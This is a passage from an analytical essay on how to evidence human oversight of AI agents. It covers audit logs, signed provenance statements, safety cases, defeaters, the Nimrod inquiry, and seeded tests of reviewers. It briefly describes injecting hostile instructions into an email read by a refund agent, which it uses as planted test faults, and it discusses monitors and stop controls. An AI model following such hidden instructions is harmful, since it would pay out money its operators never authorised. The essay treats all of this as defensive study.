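Careful reading is a poor substitute for checking a record against a second one. The researchers made one alteration in each of 115 records, mixed them with the originals, and gave them to three AI models. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%. On a different set of runs, an automatic comparison with the outside record found 64 of 66 alterations. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes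 that the service receiving an action should sign a receipt for it, which would put the second record beyond the operator's control.

Comparing two incomplete records can also give an estimate of how many actions both missed. Theodoro does this with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose an agent's telemetry contains 80 actions, the final state of its files and databases shows 60, and 48 appear in both. The telemetry recorded 48 of the 60 actions visible in the final state, or 80%, so its 80 entries suggest a total of 100. The two records together contain 92 different actions, which leaves about 8 in neither.

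Theodoro tried this on a live system by repeatedly shutting down the components that passed on the telemetry. The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical problems, and counting them as failures would lower the success rate to 90%. An interval based on two telemetry logs, without the final state, contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage tended to hit both logs.

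The method assumes that the two records miss actions independently. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs slightly more likely to lose actions that could not be seen in the final state. The interval then contained the true total in only 19% of cases, and nothing in the output revealed the problem. An auditor therefore has to check for independence by examining how the system works.

### From a session to its outcome

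Even a complete log of a session may not show what came of it. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who both work at the software company JFrog, propose a way to connect a session's log to its outcome. Their main example is a commit, a saved change to a body of code, which shows what changed but not which agent sessions led to the change.

In one example, three sessions with a coding agent produce a commit that limits how often clients can call an order service. The commit has no identifier while the sessions are running, so they can only be linked to it afterwards. A collector outside the agent's reach records each session, including the prompts and tool calls. Once the developer makes the commit, the software writes and signs a statement with the commit's hash as its subject. The statement lists the location and hash of each session log, the models and tools, the policies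 the agent received, the accountable owner and any reviewers.

A checkpoint fetches the statement before the code goes into use. It checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the logs and confirms that the statement refers to this commit. If the statement is missing or a hash does not match, the checkpoint blocks the change.

This is a useful addition to sequence numbers because the check starts from the outcome, and a commit without a statement is easy to spot, unlike a session without a log. But if the collector misses one of the three sessions, the statement will list only the other two and may still pass. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't prove that the statement includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. They describe a design and report no results from using it.

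The link is also weaker outside software development. In the customer-support example there is no commit, and the subject of the signed statement is the session log itself. The statement names the support ticket and the order but is not tied to the payment system's record. For an agent that issues refunds, the payment is the outcome an investigator would most want to confirm.

### Interpretability

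An intact and complete log may still lack information an investigator needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a database call without the query or the data it returned. The log covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct what happened. Extra fields would solve that problem, but Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that many legal questions require something more specific.

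Janssen's criterion covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, all of the form "did an event of a certain legal category stand in a certain relation to another event?" The category might be "personal data", and the relation might be that one text derives from another, or that an authorisation was valid when the agent used it. A record is enough to answer such a question if some procedure, applied to the record, gives the correct answer in every case within the question's scope. This is possible only if the record contains both the category and the relation, explicitly or in an equivalent form.

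Janssen illustrates this with two agents in one organisation. Agent A may read a deal room, a store of confidential documents about transactions such as takeovers. Agent B may send messages to a trading desk. An information barrier is supposed to keep what A reads away from the traders. The log could contain these two entries:

- 09:00, agent A reads a file in the deal room: permitted.
- 09:05, agent B sends a message to the trading desk: permitted.

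A might put a summary of the file in a shared folder, and B might base its message on that summary. Or B might write the message from public news. The barrier fails only in the first case, but the two log entries are identical in both. Checking whether each action was permitted would not reveal the breach, because the breach lies in the flow of information between the actions.

To tell the histories apart, an investigator needs a record that classifies the deal room as a source of inside information and the trading desk as a recipient that must not get it, and that traces the message back to what A read. Without the trace, the investigator sees a sensitive read and a message to a restricted recipient but no connection between them. The trace alone would show that the message drew on the file, but not that the file contained inside information.

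The example also shows why monitoring each run separately may not be enough. Under one strict definition, an information barrier holds if B's messages would have been the same had A read something else in the deal room. A single log cannot show this, because it records only what happened in one run. A more practical method is to mark the confidential text, carry the mark wherever the text goes, and count any marked message to the traders as a breach.

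But Janssen notes that the trail breaks when a summary loses the link to its source, or when a person reads something on one screen and types it into another. Language models add a further difficulty, because a record can show that confidential text was in the model's context when it wrote a message, but not necessarily that the text influenced the message. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, makes a similar point about whether an agent's memory influenced a tool call.

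Authority can also be hard to trace through a chain of agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a person's request may pass through several agents before one of them changes a database. Even if each agent has a valid identity, there may be no record connecting the final change to the task the person authorised.

### How far the criterion goes

Janssen calls the criterion necessary but not sufficient, saying it "buys legibility, not truthfulness". Someone can attach the wrong category to a document or leave out an awkward event, and the result will still look easy to interpret. The view therefore needs all three conditions.

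Janssen excludes statistical properties such as fairness, non-discrimination and robustness from the criterion, which leaves some of the most important questions outside its scope. Even in a perfectly labelled record of a hiring agent, no single entry would show a bias against women, so an investigator would have to compare many decisions. A claim that a company manages its risks is also mostly about what tends to happen or might happen. The criterion does cover whether a person could have intervened at a particular moment, and for that it requires a record of who had the authority and how much time they had. Janssen therefore argues that a log could satisfy Article 12 and still fail to support a finding about oversight.

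A more serious worry is that the criterion is close to a tautology. Janssen defines a bare log as one without categories or relations, picks four questions whose answers depend on them, and concludes that a bare log is not enough to answer them. The argument is valid but unsurprising. The phrase "equivalent form" also makes the criterion hard to refute. Suppose a law bans sales calls after 8 p.m. An ordinary log with call times seems enough to determine whether an agent broke it, but a defender of the criterion could reply that the word "call" supplies the category and the recorded time supplies the relation.

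The missing information can also be kept outside the log. In Voroshilov's experiment, the tool calls alone were not enough to identify the unlawful emails, but the firm's contact database and rules provided the missing information. Janssen's criterion is more useful for testing all the evidence available to an investigator than for designing logs. Companies could then keep some legal classifications in other systems, provided they preserved the versions that applied at the time.

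Janssen has planned an experiment to test the criterion. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases, drawn from European enforcement actions on automated decisions. The first panel would get only an action log. The second would also get a graph of what derived from what, and the third would get both these relations and the legal categories. The experts could answer yes, no or "cannot determine". If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial. When the report appeared in July 2026, Janssen had not yet recruited the experts, and no results seem to have appeared since.

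The experiment would show how much experts can infer from context. But no panel gets categories without relations, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. It also would not show whether companies would label events correctly when a correct label might incriminate them.

Janssen also predicts that collecting more logs without adding categories or relations will help less and less with the questions that remain unanswered. In the barrier example, a thousand more entries of the same kind would not help the investigator learn whether information reached the traders. The prediction is plausible when the new entries resemble the old ones, but it depends on what the extra data contains. If the company stored the full text of files and messages, an investigator might find a sentence from the deal room in a message to the desk, and so recover the missing relation without any label.

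The planned experiment would not test this prediction, because it varies the kind of information in the record rather than the amount. The closest evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who gave AI readers the outside record as well as the harness's own. On the main set of runs, the readers' success rate at identifying the fault changed by no more than two percentage points. However, they were looking for software faults, and two of the three readers had already found over 80% of them without the outside record.

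Extra logging also has drawbacks. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that keeping everything can expose private records and passwords to developers and auditors who don't need them. It recommends being able to extract the minimum evidence a dispute requires, which is possible only if someone has worked out beforehand what the dispute is likely to be about.

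## The case for argued evidence, and what safety cases have shown

A company needs to know what its logs are supposed to prove before it can decide what they need to contain. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power often start by stating a claim about a system. They then write down an argument for the claim and look for the evidence that the argument needs. On this view, a recorded fact is evidence only if a stated argument connects it to a stated claim.

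Argued evidence is usually presented as a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence defines this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment, a definition used in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011). The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021), and new British defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before approval. Kelly (2003) describes a shift of responsibility in Europe from regulators, who used to require compliance with detailed safety codes, to developers and operators, who now have to argue that their systems are acceptably safe.

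*Combining software evidence arguments and assurance* explains why a safety case needs an argument that is founded on evidence and explains what that evidence shows. The sample report from Agent Forensics lacks such an argument. It lists counts and states a conclusion about Article 14, with no reasoning to connect them.

### Breaking down a claim about oversight

Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, helped develop Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing a safety case as a diagram. The top box is a goal that states the main claim. A strategy describes how to break a goal into smaller goals, and this continues until each goal is narrow enough to link to a "solution", a reference to evidence. Other boxes contain context, which defines terms and operating conditions, and assumptions, which the case relies on without supporting. Adelard, a consultancy that makes software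 for drawing these diagrams, explains that an assumption can mark something uncertain or something another party has to deal with.

A safety case for a customer-service agent that can issue refunds of up to $100 might claim that "a competent person can stop this agent in time". The company is worried that a fault could make the agent refund people who are owed nothing. The context has to define the claim's terms. "Competent" could mean that the person has passed a test on how the agent works, and "in time" could mean before the wrong refunds reach $1,000. The case might assume that the payment system carries out instructions correctly. A natural strategy is to follow the steps from the start of the fault to the moment the agent stops, which gives six sub-claims.

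| Sub-claim | What the sample report offers | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone is on duty whenever the agent runs | Nothing | A staff rota, compared with the agent's running hours |
| 2. That person understands the agent and has the authority to stop it | Nothing | Test results and a written grant of authority |
| 3. An alert reaches that person when the agent goes wrong | Weak support: the error, the prompt drift and the two context injections suggest that the tool can record some kinds of problem | Proof that alerts go out and arrive, and the share of faults that trigger one |
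| 4. The person recognises that the agent needs to be stopped | Nothing | Results of exercises with realistic faults |
| 5. The stop control halts the agent, including any refunds in the queue | Nothing: "1 passed, 0 blocked" contains no example of a stop | Tests of the stop control on the running system |
| 6. All of this happens before the wrong refunds reach $1,000 | Nothing in the counts, though time stamps in the log could show how fast the agent works | Timed drills, from the start of a fault to the halt |

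The main claim holds only if all six are true, so excellent evidence for the third cannot make up for having nobody on the rota. The sixth also depends on the others. Suppose a faulty agent pays one wrong refund a minute. The alert takes a minute to arrive, the employee opens it three minutes later and decides within a minute, and the stop takes another minute to work. The fault lasts six minutes and costs at most about $600, so the claim holds. If the employee is at lunch and opens the alert after half an hour, the fault lasts 33 minutes and could cost $3,300.

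The sample's other lines (15 events, four decision points, and the note that the tool recorded every decision point) may be good evidence for a different claim, that an investigator could later reconstruct what the agent did.

The Agent Forensics documentation does suggest using the records as evidence. It advises users to review prompt drifts for unauthorised changes to the agent's instructions, and to audit blocked actions to check that safety mechanisms work. A company that did both, and recorded how quickly an employee noticed each unauthorised change, would have evidence for the third and fourth sub-claims.

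Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues recommend keeping a separate confidence argument alongside the main one, giving the reasons to trust its evidence. For example, if the main argument uses the fact that an operator stopped the agent in six minutes during a drill, the confidence argument might include the fact that nobody told the operator about the drill beforehand. Automated reports tend to mix the two arguments. Signatures and hash chains belong in a confidence argument because they give a reason to trust the log's entries, whatever main claim those entries are meant to support.

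### Defeaters

A case can look convincing because its author left out the reasons to doubt it. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask authors to search systematically for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or the argument for it might fail. Authors record each defeater in the case, along with any answer to it, much as safety engineers keep a running list of hazards.

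*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types, which are easy to illustrate with the refund agent:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, the agent runs all night, but the last operator goes home at 6 p.m.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Perhaps the operators in the drill knew when it would happen.
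- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but attacks the step from evidence to claim. The operator in the drill may have stopped one session of the agent, while the company now runs 50 at once.

The sample report faces an undercutting defeater. Every count in it could be correct, but the counts would be the same if no employee had been watching the agent. Better record-keeping does not answer this objection, because a hash chain, sequence numbers and a second record can only help show that the counts are correct, which nobody disputes here.

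Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a counter-case, a full argument that the main claim is false. Someone writing a counter-case for the refund agent would try to show that no competent person could stop it in time, and would probably look first at nights, holidays and lunch breaks. But Bloomfield and Rushby also want to avoid long cases stuffed with evidence "just in case", and excessive caution that leads people to reject good systems. It is much easier to overfill a case when software can produce evidence with almost no effort.

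### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance plane, XV230, which caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked or overflowed, most likely during air-to-air refuelling, and a hot pipe had ignited it. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design flaws from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. It concludes that a careful safety case would have found them and prevented the loss.

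The Nimrod safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books). BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the MOD team responsible for the Nimrod carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a conference of nuclear engineers that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss had no part in the work, and that very few of them knew the safety case existed.

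BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe, had both labels. For many of the open hazards, the reports contained only a vague recommendation for further work.

Three organisations could have stopped the case at that point. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task properly, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open. The MOD team had put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision, did not read the reports carefully, and signed off the work. QinetiQ also signed it off, without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave said in the 2017 speech that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

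The MOD team then had to deal with the remaining open hazards, and it rated H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004 a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which the review calls a missed "wake up call". But most of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

The file listed H73, and the hazard's labels accurately showed that BAE Systems had not finished assessing it. A count of open hazards would have been more useful than the presentation, because 40% were still open, which is strong evidence against the claim that the work was complete. But the count would not have supported the claim that the aircraft was safe. Even if BAE Systems had marked every hazard "Closed", someone would still have had to check whether the reasons for closing them were sound.

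Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Many were too long, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check the process that had produced the case rather than its substance. A former railway inspector had made a similar complaint at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that auditors had followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

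In an article that Haddon-Cave recommends, Kelly calls treating a document as the goal the "biggest bear-trap". He also describes a GSN diagram that claims "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and simply refers the reader to the hazard log, where the record is less tidy. He warns that elaborate coloured diagrams make people overconfident, and that the number of boxes in a diagram doesn't measure the argument's quality. The number of events in a report doesn't measure the quality of its argument either.

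Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the MOD keep them. He wanted the armed services to write them in-house, with a major role for front-line staff, and to make them much shorter. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk rather than assume safety.

### Does arguing for safety bias the result?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is the method itself. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she writes that an author can always find an argument that a system is safe, even if it is dangerous. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to prove that a system is safe concentrate on evidence that it is and interpret what they find in favour of that conclusion. Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the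 basis of an argument for safety.

The slides overstate the Nimrod evidence. Leveson says the review "placed primary responsibility" for the accident on the use of safety cases. But the review's summary divides the blame among the design flaws, the three organisations and years of cuts and reorganisation at the MOD, and it says a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft. The charge of confirmation bias does not depend on Leveson's claim about responsibility, since the assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway is a good example of the bias.

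Others share this worry. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the main criticisms of safety cases, along with a lack of guidance on how to build a good argument. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

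Leveson's alternative begins with the ways a system could cause harm. In System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers model who or what controls each part of a system, identify the constraints needed to prevent accidents, and then look for scenarios that would violate those constraints. For the refund agent, they might ask when a stop command could come too late, or when the operator could believe the agent had stopped while it was still running.

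Leveson reports that a team used STPA to look for ways in which a new US missile defence system could launch by accident. The team found so many that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of the scenarios, every component worked as intended. The result is impressive because the analysis changed a decision that people had been ready to take. But Leveson invented STPA, and the slides include no comparison with a team that wrote a safety case for the same system.

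A prescribed method probably doesn't escape confirmation bias either. In a 2014 discussion on a system safety mailing list, titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson argued that a required process is not subject to the bias, because developers follow it and do not select what to show the regulator. But an engineer who follows a required hazard analysis still decides which hazards are credible and how severe they are. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked in the same thread why the engineers who check designs for civil aviation regulators didn't suffer from the bias "in spades". His question is a fair challenge to Leveson, but it doesn't show that those engineers are free of the bias.

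A company could combine the two methods by using STPA to find the hazards and then writing a safety case to explain how it has dealt with them. Leveson's criticism would still apply to the safety case, so reviewers would need to check that it included every hazard from the analysis.

### Activity that reveals nothing

The narrower concept of "probative blindness" helps explain what went wrong at the Nimrod handover. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. They find it in accident histories and in everyday safety work. Such activities are harmful because people become more confident without learning anything about whether the system is safe.

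One way to look for it is to ask whether the result would have been different if the system had been dangerous. QinetiQ's signature fails this test because its staff had not read the reports, so they would presumably have signed even if the reports had described a fatal hazard. A drill on the refund agent passes the test if it is possible for the operator to fail the drill. The sentence "This report supports EU AI Act Article 14" fails if software prints it at the end of every session, whatever happened. The counts above that sentence vary with the agent's behaviour, so they can be evidence about the agent, but they would not vary with the operator's competence.

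Faulty reasoning can produce unwarranted confidence even when the evidence is sound. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases. They concluded that logical fallacies were frequent enough to matter and followed common themes, and they classified the fallacies to help authors and regulators spot them. In a later version, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues argue that removing the fallacies is essential to reduce risk.

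The study shows that fallacies can survive in professionally written safety cases, even though the reasoning is written down for others to criticise. In an automated evidence report, a reader often has to guess the reasoning before checking it for fallacies. Three cases are too few to estimate how common such fallacies are across industries. The study also does not show that the three systems were unsafe, because a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion.

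### What the defenders reply

Defenders of safety cases accept much of this criticism and propose remedies. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Richard Hawkins sets out a method meant to counter confirmation bias, cases written after the fact, and cases that exist only as paperwork.

The oldest remedy is to have someone independent challenge the safety case. Kelly writes that a safety case needs one person with the skill to develop it and another with the skill to criticise its assumptions, and that the critic is too often missing. The Nimrod safety case nominally had such a critic, QinetiQ, but failed anyway, which suggests that independence helps only if the reviewer reads the evidence and can refuse to sign. Bloomfield and Rushby regard competent outside reviewers as a good defence against bias, but note that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the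 end. By then, finding a serious flaw is expensive for everyone.

Explicit defeaters are meant to bring criticism forward by making authors look for objections as they write. The Nimrod safety case contained something close to a defeater in H73, a written reason why the aircraft might not be safe. If the rules had forbidden anyone to sign while a defeater remained open, and people had followed them, the 2004 handover could not have gone ahead. But the MOD team later closed H73 by calling it "Tolerable", and a rule about open defeaters would not have prevented that. So the remedy also needs a check on how people close defeaters, preferably by someone who gains nothing from closing them quickly.

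A third reply is that engineers should write the argument while they design the system. Habli and colleagues reject the objection that safety cases appear only at the end of development, and early researchers on the method at York and Adelard called for a safety case to grow with the system. An engineer who writes "the stop control halts any refunds in the queue" before building the agent may discover that the design has no way to do this, and can still add one easily. The Nimrod was already more than 30 years old when its safety case was written. Haddon-Cave agreed with Kelly and his colleague John McDermid that it is counterproductive to try to reconstruct the safety case that engineers should have written during development.

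This reply counts against reports that software assembles from a finished log. Their evidence always comes after the design, and if the claim does too, whoever writes it will be strongly tempted to pick one that fits the available records. The State Department's risk scores came about partly in this way, since they covered what its existing scanning tools could measure. A company can avoid the problem by writing its claims and sub-claims before launch and then deciding what to log.

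All three remedies are sensible, but there is little evidence that they work. Habli and colleagues conclude, "Empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak." Their admission is more credible because they work at York and have spent years developing the method. The main earlier review of safety cases' effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and accidents are so rare that any difference would take years to see. Habli and colleagues also consider the possibility that writing safety cases merely gives engineers the impression that the cases are valuable, which would be probative blindness about the method itself.

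They point out that most other safety activities lack good evidence too, so the practical question is where, if anywhere, a safety case is better than the alternatives. They outline a study of aircraft software that would compare three approaches: a safety case in GSN, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents required by DO-178C, an aviation software standard. Researchers would first measure whether engineers understood the hazards better, then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. One hypothesis is that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little difference for conventional braking software, but would reduce safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. The study would be expensive, and they doubt industry would pay for it.

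This hypothesis is encouraging for those who want safety cases for AI agents, because agents are more like the unmanned aircraft than the brakes, but it is still only a hypothesis. For now, the case for argued evidence rests mostly on logic. Readers can challenge a particular step in a written argument, which they cannot do with a bare list of counts. Whether they do so depends on who they are and what incentives they have.

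### Safety cases for advanced AI

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0 to examine an argument that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The team gathers evidence on each defeater, then either refutes it or accepts it as a residual doubt. Until the team has done this for every defeater, the safety case is incomplete and its main claim is unsupported.

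The cyberattack argument would face familiar kinds of objection. Testers may have lacked the tools that real attackers use, which would make the evidence unreliable. Even if the tests are sound, users might give the model new abilities by combining it with new software after its release. Whoever writes a safety case would have to state both objections and answer them.

The method avoids several of the faults that Haddon-Cave criticised. The MOD team accepted a safety case full of open hazards, whereas a team that followed this method could not release a model while known defeaters remained uninvestigated. The paper also proposes a way to rank defeaters so that teams tackle the most significant first. Many military safety cases sat on a shelf, but this method keeps the case open after release because new threats and vulnerabilities can create new defeaters.

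The weakest point is the option to accept a doubt. If the people who want to release a model also decide which doubts are acceptable, they could misuse "residual doubt" as "Tolerable" was misused. If a new defeater appears after release, the public may keep using the model while the team investigates, so the developer needs to decide in advance which doubts are serious enough to justify withdrawing it.

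Putting a number on the remaining doubt could make these decisions more rigorous, but the 2025 paper found it hard to do. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed technique would give working safety engineers trustworthy results. Proponents usually offer a single worked example with a plausible answer, instead of an experiment or a comparison with past cases. A figure such as "95% confident" could therefore mislead readers in much the same way as "15 events captured".

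Frontier AI also needs more independent scrutiny than most technologies. Habli and colleagues describe a rule of thumb called the McDermid Square, which an MOD standard adopted in 2007. The less familiar the problem and the solution, the more extensive the argument and evidence should be, and the more independent the reviewers. Both are unfamiliar for frontier AI. By this rule, a developer's own list of defeaters is a reasonable start, but outsiders should be able to add to it and dispute the developer's answers.

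Once a model or agent is in use, a company can use logs to check the assumptions in its safety case. Suppose the safety case for a refund agent assumes that an operator sees every alert within three minutes, but the log contains an alert that nobody opened for an hour. That single entry is a reason to reopen the case, and the company can find it automatically if someone has written down the three-minute assumption.

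## The case for testing controls instead of counting their records

A log can show that an operator opened every alert within three minutes. It may contain little evidence of whether the operator would recognise a serious fault, because such faults can be so rare that none has happened yet. The company can find out by deliberately creating a fault and checking whether anyone catches it. On this view, a company has good evidence that a control works only if the control has passed a test it could have failed.

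US Justice Department guidance tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's compliance programme works in practice, as well as whether it is well designed. A count of the reviews staff completed would show only that the reviews took place.

### How a seeded test works

A seeded test places known faults among real cases and measures the detection rate, which is the share of the faults that a reviewer or monitor catches. Suppose the refund agent can also propose refunds above $100, which employees approve or refuse, and that they see about 2,000 proposals a month. The test has four steps:

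1. Choose realistic faults. The tester writes 60 bad refunds. Twenty pay a customer twice, 20 are for goods that nobody returned, and 20 follow instructions that an outsider hid in an email to the agent.
2. Hide them among real cases. The tester spreads the 60 over the month in random order, so that they make up about 3% of what the reviewers see.
3. Record catches and misses. The tester decides beforehand what counts as a catch. A reviewer who refuses a bad refund only because a form is incomplete has not caught the fault.
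4. Calculate the detection rate and its uncertainty.

If the reviewers catch 45 of the 60, the detection rate is 75%. Another 60 faults would probably give a slightly different figure, so the tester also needs the range of true rates that fit the result. The share caught in a test with n faults varies around the true rate p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% interval contains every p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 75%. Those 1.96 standard errors come to about 12 percentage points at p = 63% and about 9 points at p = 84%, so the interval runs from about 63% to 84%. With 240 faults and the same share caught, it would run from 69% to 80%.

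The 75% average can hide a weakness. Perhaps the reviewers caught 19 of the 20 double payments, 18 of the 20 refunds for unreturned goods and only 8 of the 20 cases that came from hidden instructions. A thief who learned this would use hidden instructions, so the company should worry more about the 40% catch rate for those cases than about the average.

The tester should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who refused every refund would catch all 60 faults. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when faults are rare. If 10 records in 1,000 were altered, the best AI reader in the study by Dai and colleagues would flag about five of them and about 50 genuine ones.

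The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between planted and real faults or for reviewers behaving differently during the test. Even a rough detection rate is useful, though, because a month with no recorded violations is much weaker evidence of compliance if reviewers miss one bad refund in four.

### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports have long used seeded tests, because a screener can work for years without seeing a real bomb. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags, and EU rules require extra training for screeners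 who score below a threshold.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these fake threats, which 728 screeners saw over four years at one European airport. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, so 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. That is enough for a first indication, but if a score has consequences for the individual, the usual recommendation is at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. By this standard, 60 faults shared among six refund reviewers would give a rough idea of the whole process but reveal very little about which reviewer needs training.

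The scores also predicted results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Across nearly 1,200 of these tests, a screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79% of the items, a lower rate than for the fake images. The image scores are useful for comparing screeners, but they overestimate how many real weapons the screeners would find.

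Covert tests in the United States have gone much worse. According to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*, government auditors got weapons and fake explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts in 2015. If those attempts were typical, three catches in 70 imply a detection rate between 1% and 12%.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, screened about 660 million passengers in fiscal year 2014, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016). Roth (2016), the inspector general whose office ran the tests, told a Senate committee in *Frustrated Travelers* that the results were "troubling and disappointing" and that the TSA faced more passengers than ever before. Even a complete and accurate log of those screenings would have had the same total if screeners had missed every weapon.

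The tests also helped to locate the problem. Inserted images measure only how well a screener reads an X-ray, whereas a covert test can also involve body scanners, hand searches and the rules staff follow. Roth reported failures in technology, procedures and human judgement, with some layers of security "simply missing". The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) again found weaknesses in all three after another round of tests at 20 airports in 2017. The detailed results are secret, but International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cites an unnamed source's claim that about 80% of the 2017 tests failed.

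A company with a refund agent could make the same distinction. Placing a bad refund directly in the review queue would test the reviewers. Sending the agent a malicious email would also test whether the software raises an alert and whether the alert reaches anyone.

When a contractor took over the TSA's covert tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local TSA staff ran them. The TSA concluded that its earlier pass rates had probably been too high. Even a test that a control could in theory fail may be easy to pass if the testers know the people being tested or would rather not report a failure.

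### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, explain that a factory could shop around for an auditor who would report what it wanted. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably never took the measurements.

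The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants again for a random 20% of the auditor's readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
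- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A back-check closely resembles a seeded test. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the worker reports it. They consider back-checks a good substitute because pollution already varies unpredictably, so nobody has to plant a change.

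Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at some of the factories that had kept the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

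The new system reduced false readings of this kind by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution at the factories under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Part of the measured effect comes from a few factories under the old system with extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

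A regulator who only counted audit reports would have missed this, because about 70% of factories filed a report each year under either system, with no statistically significant difference between the two systems.

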